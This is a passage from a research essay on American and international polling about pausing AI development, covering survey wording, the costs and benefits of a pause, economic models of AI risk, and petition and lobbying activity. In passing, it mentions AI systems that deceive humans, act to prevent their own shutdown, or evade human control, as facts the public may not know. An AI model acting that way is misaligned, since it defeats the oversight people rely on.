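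Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. If the two kinds appeared equally often, they won about 56% and 44% of the time. This effect was about four times as large as that of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

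The 56% to 44% lead is not directly comparable with the 82% who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement, because a proposal that put safety first could still lose on its other features. The experiment does suggest that the preference for safety is real, since it appeared even when respondents had to choose between packages and could not simply agree with a statement. It cannot show whether people want a pause, because none of the packages included one. The results are also discouraging for a pause by international agreement, since Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

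### Opinions formed on the spot

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions several times over four years. On some issues, many changed sides so erratically that they seemed to be answering at random. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had made one up because an interviewer wanted an answer. He called these answers "non-attitudes".

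Many Americans probably have non-attitudes about AI policy, because few know much about the technology. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans say they understand the basics of how AI works, but that people know less than they think. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, fewer than half of respondents knew whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer knew whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Both abilities are central to the case for a pause.

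Some respondents also seem to attach little importance to their own alarming answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of those polled named AI as one of their top two issues, and about 25% said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of this last group may feel that politicians can do nothing about it, but it is hard to believe that most of them had thought through what they were predicting.

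Guessing can't explain the AI Policy Institute's largest majorities, though. People who guess between two options split about evenly, which pulls the result towards a tie. Only 8% of voters chose no regulation over guardrails. Even if all of them were guessing, only about another 8% would have guessed the other way, so guessers would make up at most about 16% of the sample. If the same people also guessed between a pause and guardrails, they would account for about 8 of the pause's 21 points, leaving about 13% of voters who actually prefer a pause. This estimate would be wrong if people without an opinion tended to choose "guardrails" because it sounds reassuring.

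Changes over time can help distinguish guesses from opinions. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Random answers would not produce opposite shifts like these. Many people's answers probably depended on which party was in power. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in 2026, so support for strict regulation seems to depend less on party loyalty than confidence in AI does.

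The best test would be to repeat Converse's method. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey in which 1,241 people answered the same core questions about AI in early 2026 and again that summer. The centre's tables give separate totals for each round. Totals can stay the same when many people switch sides in opposite directions, so only comparing each person's two answers would show how many had settled opinions.

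### Binding limits and a halt

Voters favor binding limits on AI however pollsters ask. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required reviews was lower among voters under 35, at 50%. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in closely contested House and Senate races preferred guardrails, while 6–8% preferred no regulation.

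Organisations other than the institute have found similar results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported giving the federal government power to block a risky one. Labow reports that eight in 10 adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

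Support for rules also persists after people hear at least one argument against them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 about five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five.

A preference for a halt over strict rules is much more fragile. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 21% of voters held this preference, and 30% of adults chose to stop development when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. Most people who support a pause would apparently accept a weaker measure if it were compulsory.

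Strict rules could have the same effect as a halt. The institute's guardrails would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from evading human control. If no company could show that a more powerful model met that standard, a government that strictly enforced the rule would have to keep all such models off the market. The institute did not ask the 66% who preferred guardrails whether they would accept that result.

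## What would a pause cost the people who endorse it?

Pollsters who ask about a pause rarely mention what respondents would give up. A sceptic could reply that there is little to mention. No law depends on one person's answer to a poll, and if a pause did take effect, the chatbot on that person's phone would keep working. They would miss out only on later systems, which might have arrived late or done them little good, and they wouldn't feel the loss of a cure that no one had discovered.

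*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by jacobjacob, is a 2023 conversation between Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Elmore thought that for most of the world, waiting longer for human-level AI was a fair trade for more safety. Miles suspected that people were in no hurry because they didn't realise such AI was possible or didn't understand what it could do for them. He also half-remembered reading that the movement to abolish slavery caught on in places with maple syrup, an affordable substitute for sugar, "so being moral was cheaper for them". Even if that history is right, those abolitionists may have been sincere.

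Sceptics of the AI polls have also pointed out that almost half of American adults say they support a ban on factory farming, though most people go on eating its products. But that ban would take away food people buy every week, while a pause would let them keep the AI tools they already use. If supporters would give up little under a pause, their support should hold up better than support for a ban on factory farming.

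### The price of a single answer

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed the general theory of expressive choice in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argued that because one vote almost never decides a large election, people vote less like shoppers, who get what they choose, and more like fans cheering for a team.

Suppose a pause would cost a household $2,000 a year, and there is a one in ten million chance that one member's answer decides whether it happens. The expected cost of saying yes is $2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.0002 a year, or a fiftieth of a cent. If saying yes gives that person a feeling of responsibility worth even one cent, the feeling is worth fifty times the expected cost. The same person might refuse if the decision were theirs alone, because saying yes would then cost the household the full $2,000.

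In general, people who consider only their own interests will say yes when e > p(C − B). Here e is the extra satisfaction they get from saying yes rather than no, p is the chance that their answer decides whether the policy is adopted, C is what they would lose from the policy, and B is what they would gain. When p is tiny, even a small positive e is enough for them to say yes.

The calculation changes if people care about others. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so a pause costing each of them $2,000 would cost $260 billion. One ten-millionth of that is $26,000. Someone who gives other people's money a thousandth of the weight of their own would still have $26 at stake, far more than the one-cent feeling. People can therefore have good reason to answer carefully even when their own household has almost nothing at stake.

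### Saying no is free too

Saying yes and saying no both have little consequence for the person answering, so low stakes alone cannot explain why most people say yes. If e is zero in the formula, a person says yes whenever B is greater than C, however small p is, because the tiny chance of deciding the matter shrinks the costs and the benefits equally.

In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, most voters chose a pause over no regulation, but few chose it over guardrails. Voters gave up nothing by answering any of these questions, so something else must explain the difference.

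To account for a majority in favour of a pause, the sceptic also has to explain what pushes people towards yes. It could be social approval, if people expect others to think better of them for wanting caution. This seems weak in an online poll, where no interviewer hears the answer. It is also not obvious that opposing a pause is embarrassing in the way that admitting indifference to animal cruelty would be, since plenty of people would happily tell an interviewer that they like new technology.

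Moral satisfaction is a more plausible motive, since a vote for caution can feel responsible even in private. But people can also find it satisfying to support progress, or their country against China. The sceptic would need to show that supporting caution is more satisfying than supporting either of these.

The remaining explanation is Miles's, that people support a pause because they don't know what they would lose by it. People do misjudge how AI benefits them. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres help to fund schools and hold down property taxes, but 51% of residents think they make tax bills worse, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*. But ignorance can also reduce support for a pause. Many Americans don't know that AI can deceive people, and learning this might make some of them more supportive. Ignorance inflates support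 only if people overlook more reasons against a pause than reasons for one.

The simplest alternative explanation is that most people think a pause would do more good than harm, and say so because they lose nothing by being honest.

### What low costs do to attitudes

Environmental researchers have studied a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) proposed the low-cost hypothesis, that concern for the environment affects behaviour mainly when acting on it is cheap and convenient. Data from a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany supported the hypothesis.

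Keuschnigg and Kratz (2018) argue in *Thou Shalt Recycle* that concerned people get some satisfaction from living up to their principles, which can make up for a small inconvenience but not for a large one. As the effort grows, concerned people begin to behave like everyone else. Researchers can test this with a statistical model that includes effort, concern and the product of the two. A negative coefficient on the product means concern matters less as effort rises.

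Several earlier studies supported the low-cost hypothesis, but when a German city began collecting recycling from people's homes, concern explained less of who recycled, even though recycling had become easier. Keuschnigg and Kratz suspected that social norms were responsible. They surveyed 754 people in Munich and measured how far each had to walk to the nearest recycling site. About 80% fully recycled their glass, and neighbours frowned on those who didn't, whereas only about half fully recycled their plastics. The researchers concluded that the low-cost hypothesis applies only where such norms are weak. Where norms are strong, even people who care little will recycle if it is easy, so differences in concern show up only when recycling takes some effort.

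Answering a poll takes about as little effort as any political act, so under the low-cost hypothesis people's answers should closely reflect their attitudes. But the answers may be a poor measure of how strong those attitudes are. Keuschnigg and Kratz quote earlier researchers who wrote that an action can be "so easy to do that everyone's attitude is strong enough". That would explain why many Americans backed a pause in 2023 without worrying much about AI. A slight preference was enough for them to say yes, but it probably wouldn't be enough to make them donate or spend a day at a protest.

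### Who would lose

A pause would most harm people who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped discover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, and that delay matters most to the old and the seriously ill. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die first.

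In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

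These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but a pause only delays the launch. A remaining life expectancy of forty years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk of catastrophe today is 10%, a one-year pause would improve the average person's prospects only if it cut that risk to below about 7.7%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the pause would have to remove the risk entirely to leave them no worse off. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best policy is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

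Older people would lose most from a delay, yet they seem especially keen to slow down. Nearly eight in ten Americans aged 65 and over told YouGov in May 2026 that AI was moving too fast, compared with about two-thirds of those under 30 (Solis, 2026). Older people may not expect AI to lengthen their lives, or they may care more about what it does to their grandchildren. Some also don't see delay as the main threat. Writing at 58 in *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says that AI might kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for speeding ahead "abhorrent".

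Slower growth would affect everyone, but nobody knows by how much. If incomes grew by 2% a year during a five-year pause instead of 3%, a household earning $80,000 at the start would end up with about $4,400 a year less. If AI would have raised growth to 10%, the gap would be about $40,000 a year. The essay *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* treats the larger loss as plausible and compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because a halt would hold back most other technologies too. One reader replied that growth would pass 5% a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, as companies put existing systems into robots. But if governments enforced a pause by limiting the supply of AI chips, robot makers would run short of them too.

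Savers could lose money much sooner. Someone with $100,000 in a pension fund, 30% of it in companies whose value depends on AI progress, would lose $10,000 if a pause cut those companies' share prices by a third. Unlike a missed cure, that loss would appear on their next statement. People without investments would avoid this loss, but they could still suffer if a fall in the stock market caused a recession.

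Builders and electricians would lose work if a pause also stopped the construction of data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. They would lose less from a halt to training alone, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models. Employees of AI companies might lose their jobs, or their shares might lose value, but they make up a tiny share of respondents in any national poll.

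A country that paused alone could also lose ground to its rivals in industry and defence. An international agreement would remove most of this risk but make other losses worse. If only the United States paused, American patients might still benefit from a drug that Chinese AI had helped to discover, but under a global pause no patients would.

### Who would gain

Many workers see AI as a threat to their income. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that only 7% of Americans think AI will increase the number of jobs. An Ipsos poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) found that almost 75% want the government to act to prevent job losses.

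For these workers, a pause could be a kind of insurance. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and would need six months to find another job would lose $30,000 if they were laid off. A pause that cost them $2,000 a year would pay for itself if it lowered their yearly chance of losing the job by 7 percentage points. Their support would be self-interested, and they might still support a pause after learning what it would cost them. But they could be overestimating the protection, because employers could keep replacing people with existing AI.

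A pause would benefit some people locally if it slowed the building of data centres. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them.

Everyone would gain if a pause made a catastrophe less likely, and standard economics places a high dollar value on that gain. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause that cost someone $2,000 would be worth it if it lowered their risk of dying by at least one in 5,000.

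Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing it. This is an argument for spending on safety while development continues, and it supports a pause only if pausing is an effective way to reduce the risk. Still, someone who accepts these numbers and endorses a pause thinks the reduction in risk is worth more than the cost.

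### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones (2023), weighs the gains from AI against the danger. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", but they show what determines whether the gains justify the danger.

Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction, or v(c) = g/δ. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until v reaches 10.

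How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists often measure it with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction during that time.

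When γ is 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Well-being is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. They already have most of the well-being they could ever get from consumption and would lose all of it by dying, so the best plan is to stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, already below 6, and society should stop at once whether γ is 1 or 2.

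In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
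| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do, and they can directly offset the years people could lose in a catastrophe. Miles's worry that people overlook what they would lose by waiting is therefore much more serious for medicine than for wealth, where a supporter of a pause may be overlooking little.

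Jones's models also imply that poorer people give up more by stopping. When γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, an average American should want to stop at once. Someone with half the average consumption should want to continue until their consumption has grown by about 71%, assuming they share fully in the growth. Most polls on a pause come from the United States, where people are richer than in most of the world and so would give up less by stopping.

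The models probably overstate the case against a temporary pause. Jones leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2026) built on his work in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner acting for humanity might do best not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. Like Jones, they found that this conclusion could change if consumption could increase people's well-being without limit.

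### Losing a tool and forgoing one

People react very differently when they lose an AI system they already use. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from just 381 accounts in the campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it, for example at work. One user called it a "partner in my creative business".

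Many users also resented having no choice. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% against 15%). Lai's sample shows that some people will fight for a particular model even when the company offers them a newer one it describes as more advanced. The sample included only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so it cannot show how most ChatGPT users felt.

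A pause on AI development would not take away the models that people have named, confided in or built businesses around. It might help people who are attached to an old model, because companies would have fewer new ones to replace it with. A pause is therefore easier to accept than a ban on using today's AI, so a poll that finds support for a pause is poor evidence of support for a ban.

AI's future benefits may become harder to give up. Patients helped by one AI-designed drug will find it easier to imagine the next one. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, expects that once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, the money to be made from improving it further will make a pause much harder to achieve. But he adds that people who lose their jobs to AI may want a pause far more than they do now.

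## Does support survive when a cost is named?

When pollsters warn Americans that caution would slow AI down, about eight in ten still choose caution. Support is weaker when the stated downside is China taking the lead or the United States giving up some control over its AI. No pollster appears to have told people that a pause would cost them a particular sum.

### Slower progress as the price

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI. In the survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain its rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities ...". Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The question was balanced,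 since both options had a drawback.

Slower AI isn't much of a drawback, though, to the many Americans who already think AI is developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative impact and may see slower development as a benefit. The word "maintain" in Gallup's question also made the cautious option easier to accept, because it suggested keeping existing rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

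The 2025 Harris poll mentioned a more tangible loss. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right "even if that delays breakthroughs", while the other 23% wanted companies to move quickly and accept some mistakes. Baby boomers, who have the least time to wait for a medical breakthrough, were the keenest on going slowly, at 91%. But the question didn't specify which breakthroughs would be delayed, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned a treatment for dementia arriving five years late.

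Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online in January and February 2026. It first asked how important various principles were, then asked again with drawbacks attached. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support "barely moved". Verifying that AI is trustworthy was still important to 86% "even if it slows innovation", and holding companies accountable was important to 87% "even if this creates liability risks for companies". A cost that falls on a company is easy to accept, and many respondents may have seen liability as the purpose of accountability.

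Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 survey in which 47% wanted to slow development, 24% wanted to speed it up and 29% took neither side. The question mentioned both worries about safety and the argument that faster development would bring technology that "makes our lives better and our economies richer". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a mid-2025 survey in which 67% favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place. That question mentioned no cost, only that "some experts" had proposed the pause. Support was 20 points lower when the question mentioned a benefit of faster development, as a sceptic would predict, but the difference could also come from the 18 months between the surveys or from the different policies and answer options.

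### Losing the lead to China

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. They preferred "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" to "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" by 80% to 19%. The drawback of careful development here is national, the possible loss of that lead, and it is only implied in the question. A voter could therefore choose careful development and still expect America to stay ahead.

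Napolitan News Service (2026) named a possible loss when describing strict regulation. In March 2026 it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%. This 10-point lead is far smaller than Fox's 61-point lead, but the two questions differ in more than the mention of a loss. Someone can think strict rules carry the bigger risk and still want careful development.

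Change Research also stated the trade-off directly when it polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Voters also cared about the race, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Gallup similarly found that 79% of its respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held that view while also choosing safety rules over speed.

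In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked respondents about AI policy, raised the threat of China leading in AI, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits. The true effect of the warning may be smaller, because respondents who hear it and then get the same question again can guess which answer the pollster wants.

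Fathom found much weaker support for a pause by international agreement than for slowing down in general. When no trade-off was mentioned, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) until people understand the risks better. When the choice was between international coordination and full American control, 49% preferred coordination and 41% preferred American control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34%, a loss of more than a quarter of supporters, when it would require the United States to cede control.

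Mentioning a loss of control explains at most part of the fall from 83% to 34%, because many Americans are reluctant to coordinate AI policy with other countries even when a pollster doesn't mention it. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating and acting independently. Working with allies is more popular. In the Gallup survey, 61% wanted to develop AI with allies of some kind, and only 14% wanted the United States to work alone. But a pause that stopped all the leading developers would need the participation of China, which is not an ally.

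| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Who would bear it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Missing technology that improves lives and enriches economies | Everyone, by an unstated amount | 47% slow down, 24% speed up |
| Axios (Harris poll), 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | Vague | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Slower AI development | Vague | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
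| Fox News, December 2025 | A smaller lead over China, only implied | The country | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| Fathom, early 2026 | Slower innovation | Vague | 86% still call verification important |
| Axios (Fathom poll), early 2026 | Ceding some control over AI | The country | 34% support cooperation, down from 47% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the leader | The country | 43% fear light rules more, 33% strict rules |
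| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | China might take the lead | The country | Majority for stricter rules |

### A price on building AI

Polls that name a dollar cost have attached it to building AI rather than pausing it. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,093 adults, of whom 37% supported a new data centre near their home and 28% opposed it. Support halved when the centre would add $10 a month to energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that an extra $5 a month cut support to 23%, a loss of nearly two in five supporters, and an extra $50 cut it to 12%.

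The political scientist Christopher Borick told Plautz and Marshall that such a quick decline shows how fragile support is. Support for a pause could be just as fragile. But the poll also shows that the most familiar personal cost in the AI debate, a higher electricity bill, comes from building more AI. Support for a pause might rise if a pollster mentioned that it would keep bills down.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked those who did not support a local data centre how much money it would take to gain their support (*Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). The institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* gives a median of $10,000, but 22% would need more than $1 million. These sums do not show what opponents would pay to keep a data centre away, because people usually demand more to accept something they dislike than they would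 pay to avoid it. Respondents also lose nothing by naming a high figure in a survey.

### What happens when climate policy has a price

The University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute and AP-NORC have repeatedly asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their energy bills to fight climate change. According to Plautz and Marshall, a majority supported $1 a month in 2023, but only 43% supported $10 and 36% supported $40. Quadrupling the fee from $10 to $40 reduced support by only seven points. Some people seem to reject almost any noticeable fee, while others would pay a substantial one.

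The exact figures are uncertain, because AP-NORC's own summary of its 2023 survey put support for the $1 fee at 38%, down from 52% in 2021. If that is right, support fell 14 points in two years while the fee stayed the same. A single poll on the price of an AI pause would likewise be an unreliable guide to later support, especially in a year when AI is often in the news.

People in many countries say they would pay much more. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Another 6% would give a smaller share. For a household earning $80,000 a year, 1% is about $67 a month. Willingness was lower in richer countries, so the global figure is not a good guide to Americans. The survey question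 also used the word "contribute", which is more attractive than "fee", and respondents did not have to pay anything.

Naming a price in a survey only partly solves the problem that people can express support without giving anything up, because they can also say they would pay without having to do so.

### Hypothetical bias

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. To measure it, researchers typically ask one group whether they would buy something or give to a cause at a certain price, and make another group the same offer with real money. If the first group says it would pay $30 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio of hypothetical to real payments is 1.5.

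In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons, from 28 studies, of what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The median ratio of the two was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean was 2.60, because a few studies found much larger overstatements. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) put the average ratio at about three. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods. A pause is a public good because people would benefit from it whether or not they paid for it.

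The bias is not inevitable. Carson and Groves (2007) argued that people have reason to answer a single yes-or-no question honestly if they believe that the result could affect a decision and that they would have to pay. Johnston (2006) found no significant difference between survey answers and votes in a binding referendum on a public water supply in Rhode Island. But referendum voters may also be voting to express themselves, as Brennan and Lomasky argued. Johnston's result suggests that a good survey can predict how people would vote on a costly policy, but it doesn't show what each of them would pay if the choice were theirs alone.

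### How to measure willingness to pay for a pause

No published study appears to have measured what people would pay for an AI pause. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones derives his figure of $100,000 per person from the value policymakers place on a life, not from a survey. Neither the policy packages Lundgren and Tallberg tested nor the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions included prices.

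A survey could first specify which systems a pause would cover, how long it would last and what would end it. Each respondent would see one randomly chosen monthly cost to their household and vote for or against the pause at that cost. People who see only one cost cannot adjust their answers to look consistent. The survey would also have to explain where the cost would come from, such as higher prices or taxes, because respondents who don't believe in the cost will ignore it. With five costs and 500 people at each, the margin of error for the difference in support between any two costs would be about six percentage points.

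The researcher could make the vote matter by promising to send the results to members of Congress working on the Sanders-Casar bill, and then sending them. A follow-up question would ask respondents whether they expected the results to have any influence. If support at $50 a month were much lower among those who did, the others would seem to have said yes more readily because they thought their answers had no consequences.

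The following invented numbers show two ways the vote could turn out, both starting from 68% support when no cost is named.

| Monthly cost per household | Steep curve (invented) | Flat curve (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 68% | 68% |
| $5 | 45% | 65% |
| $20 | 28% | 61% |
| $50 | 17% | 56% |
| $100 | 10% | 50% |

On the steep curve, the pause loses its majority at about $4 a month, so most of its supporters want it only if it is nearly free. On the flat curve, half the public would still vote for it at $100. A poll that named no price would report 68% support either way. Even the steep curve would be compatible with a committed minority, because one person in ten would vote to pay at least $1,200 a year.

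Hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate in surveys what one would pay, would lower these dollar amounts. If people exaggerated threefold, half the public would pay $33 a month on the flat curve instead of $100, and on the steep curve majority support would end at a little over $1 a month. A pause costing each household $2,000 a year would come to $167 a month, and neither curve shows majority support at that price.

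If support fell steeply as the cost rose, people might still care about the danger but doubt that the pause would work, or think that AI companies should pay for it. The researcher could ask those who voted no for their reasons, and give some respondents a version in which the companies bear the cost.

The study should also vary how much a pause is said to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In an experiment from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The respondents seemed to be paying for the feeling of having helped, whatever the number of birds. If people would pay the same for a pause that cut the risk by a tenth as for one that cut it by half, their answers would be weak evidence of how much they valued safety.

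Finally, the researcher could test the answers with real money. Andre and colleagues have done this for climate change. They asked Americans to split $450 between themselves and a climate charity, then carried out the choices of a few people drawn at random. An AI study could pay each respondent a $10 bonus and let them keep it or give some to a group campaigning for a pause. Other respondents, chosen at random, could instead give to a group that opposes a pause, or to a food bank. Without these comparisons, the researcher could mistake generosity for support for a pause.

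The donation would measure whether people will pay to promote a pause, while the vote would measure whether they accept what the policy itself would cost them. Someone could keep the $10 bonus and still sincerely vote to pay $20 a month, because a small donation would hardly make a pause more likely, whereas a law would make everyone else pay too.

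## What do people do about AI as users, donors and voters?

No study has yet used real money to test what people would give up for a pause, so the best evidence is what they already do about AI. Quitting a useful tool or turning away a local employer can be a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, which takes a minute.

### Signatures and messages

The website of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from Ekō, which runs online petitions. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same statement, perhaps because the two counts date from different months.

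The institute's survey found that 64% of American adults want an immediate pause, which would be about 170 million people. Even the higher count comes to only one signature for every 1,300 of them, and people in other countries could sign too. Signing takes almost no effort, so effort can't explain such a low number. Most supporters have probably never seen the statement, because a petition mostly reaches people who already follow the subject or know someone who does, whereas pollsters seek people out.

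Ekō's *The Human Statement* has attracted more signatures, with 340,000 towards a target of one million. But it asks only that powerful AI remain under "meaningful human control", a milder demand that someone who opposes a pause could also support.

Signatures also reveal little about why people sign. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the names to lawmakers. The YouTuber Lindsay Nikole signed mainly to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation. The campaign advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but those subscribers do not necessarily share the creators' views on AI.

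Writing to a lawmaker takes longer than signing, though campaign websites make it quick. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has helped Americans send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Far fewer people sent them. For 2025, ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the group's mailing list at over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. Even if nobody wrote twice, about four in five had never written, although they cared enough to join the list and knew how to help. The post estimates that the emails persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to support the campaign, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.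 ControlAI's private briefings worked much better, winning over about half of the British lawmakers who attended.

Petillo's policymaker said that ten letters in a week would be enough. Ten letters arriving together may have more influence than a thousand scattered emails, but the policymaker may also have made that promise as easily as people answer yes in a poll.

### Using AI while worrying about it

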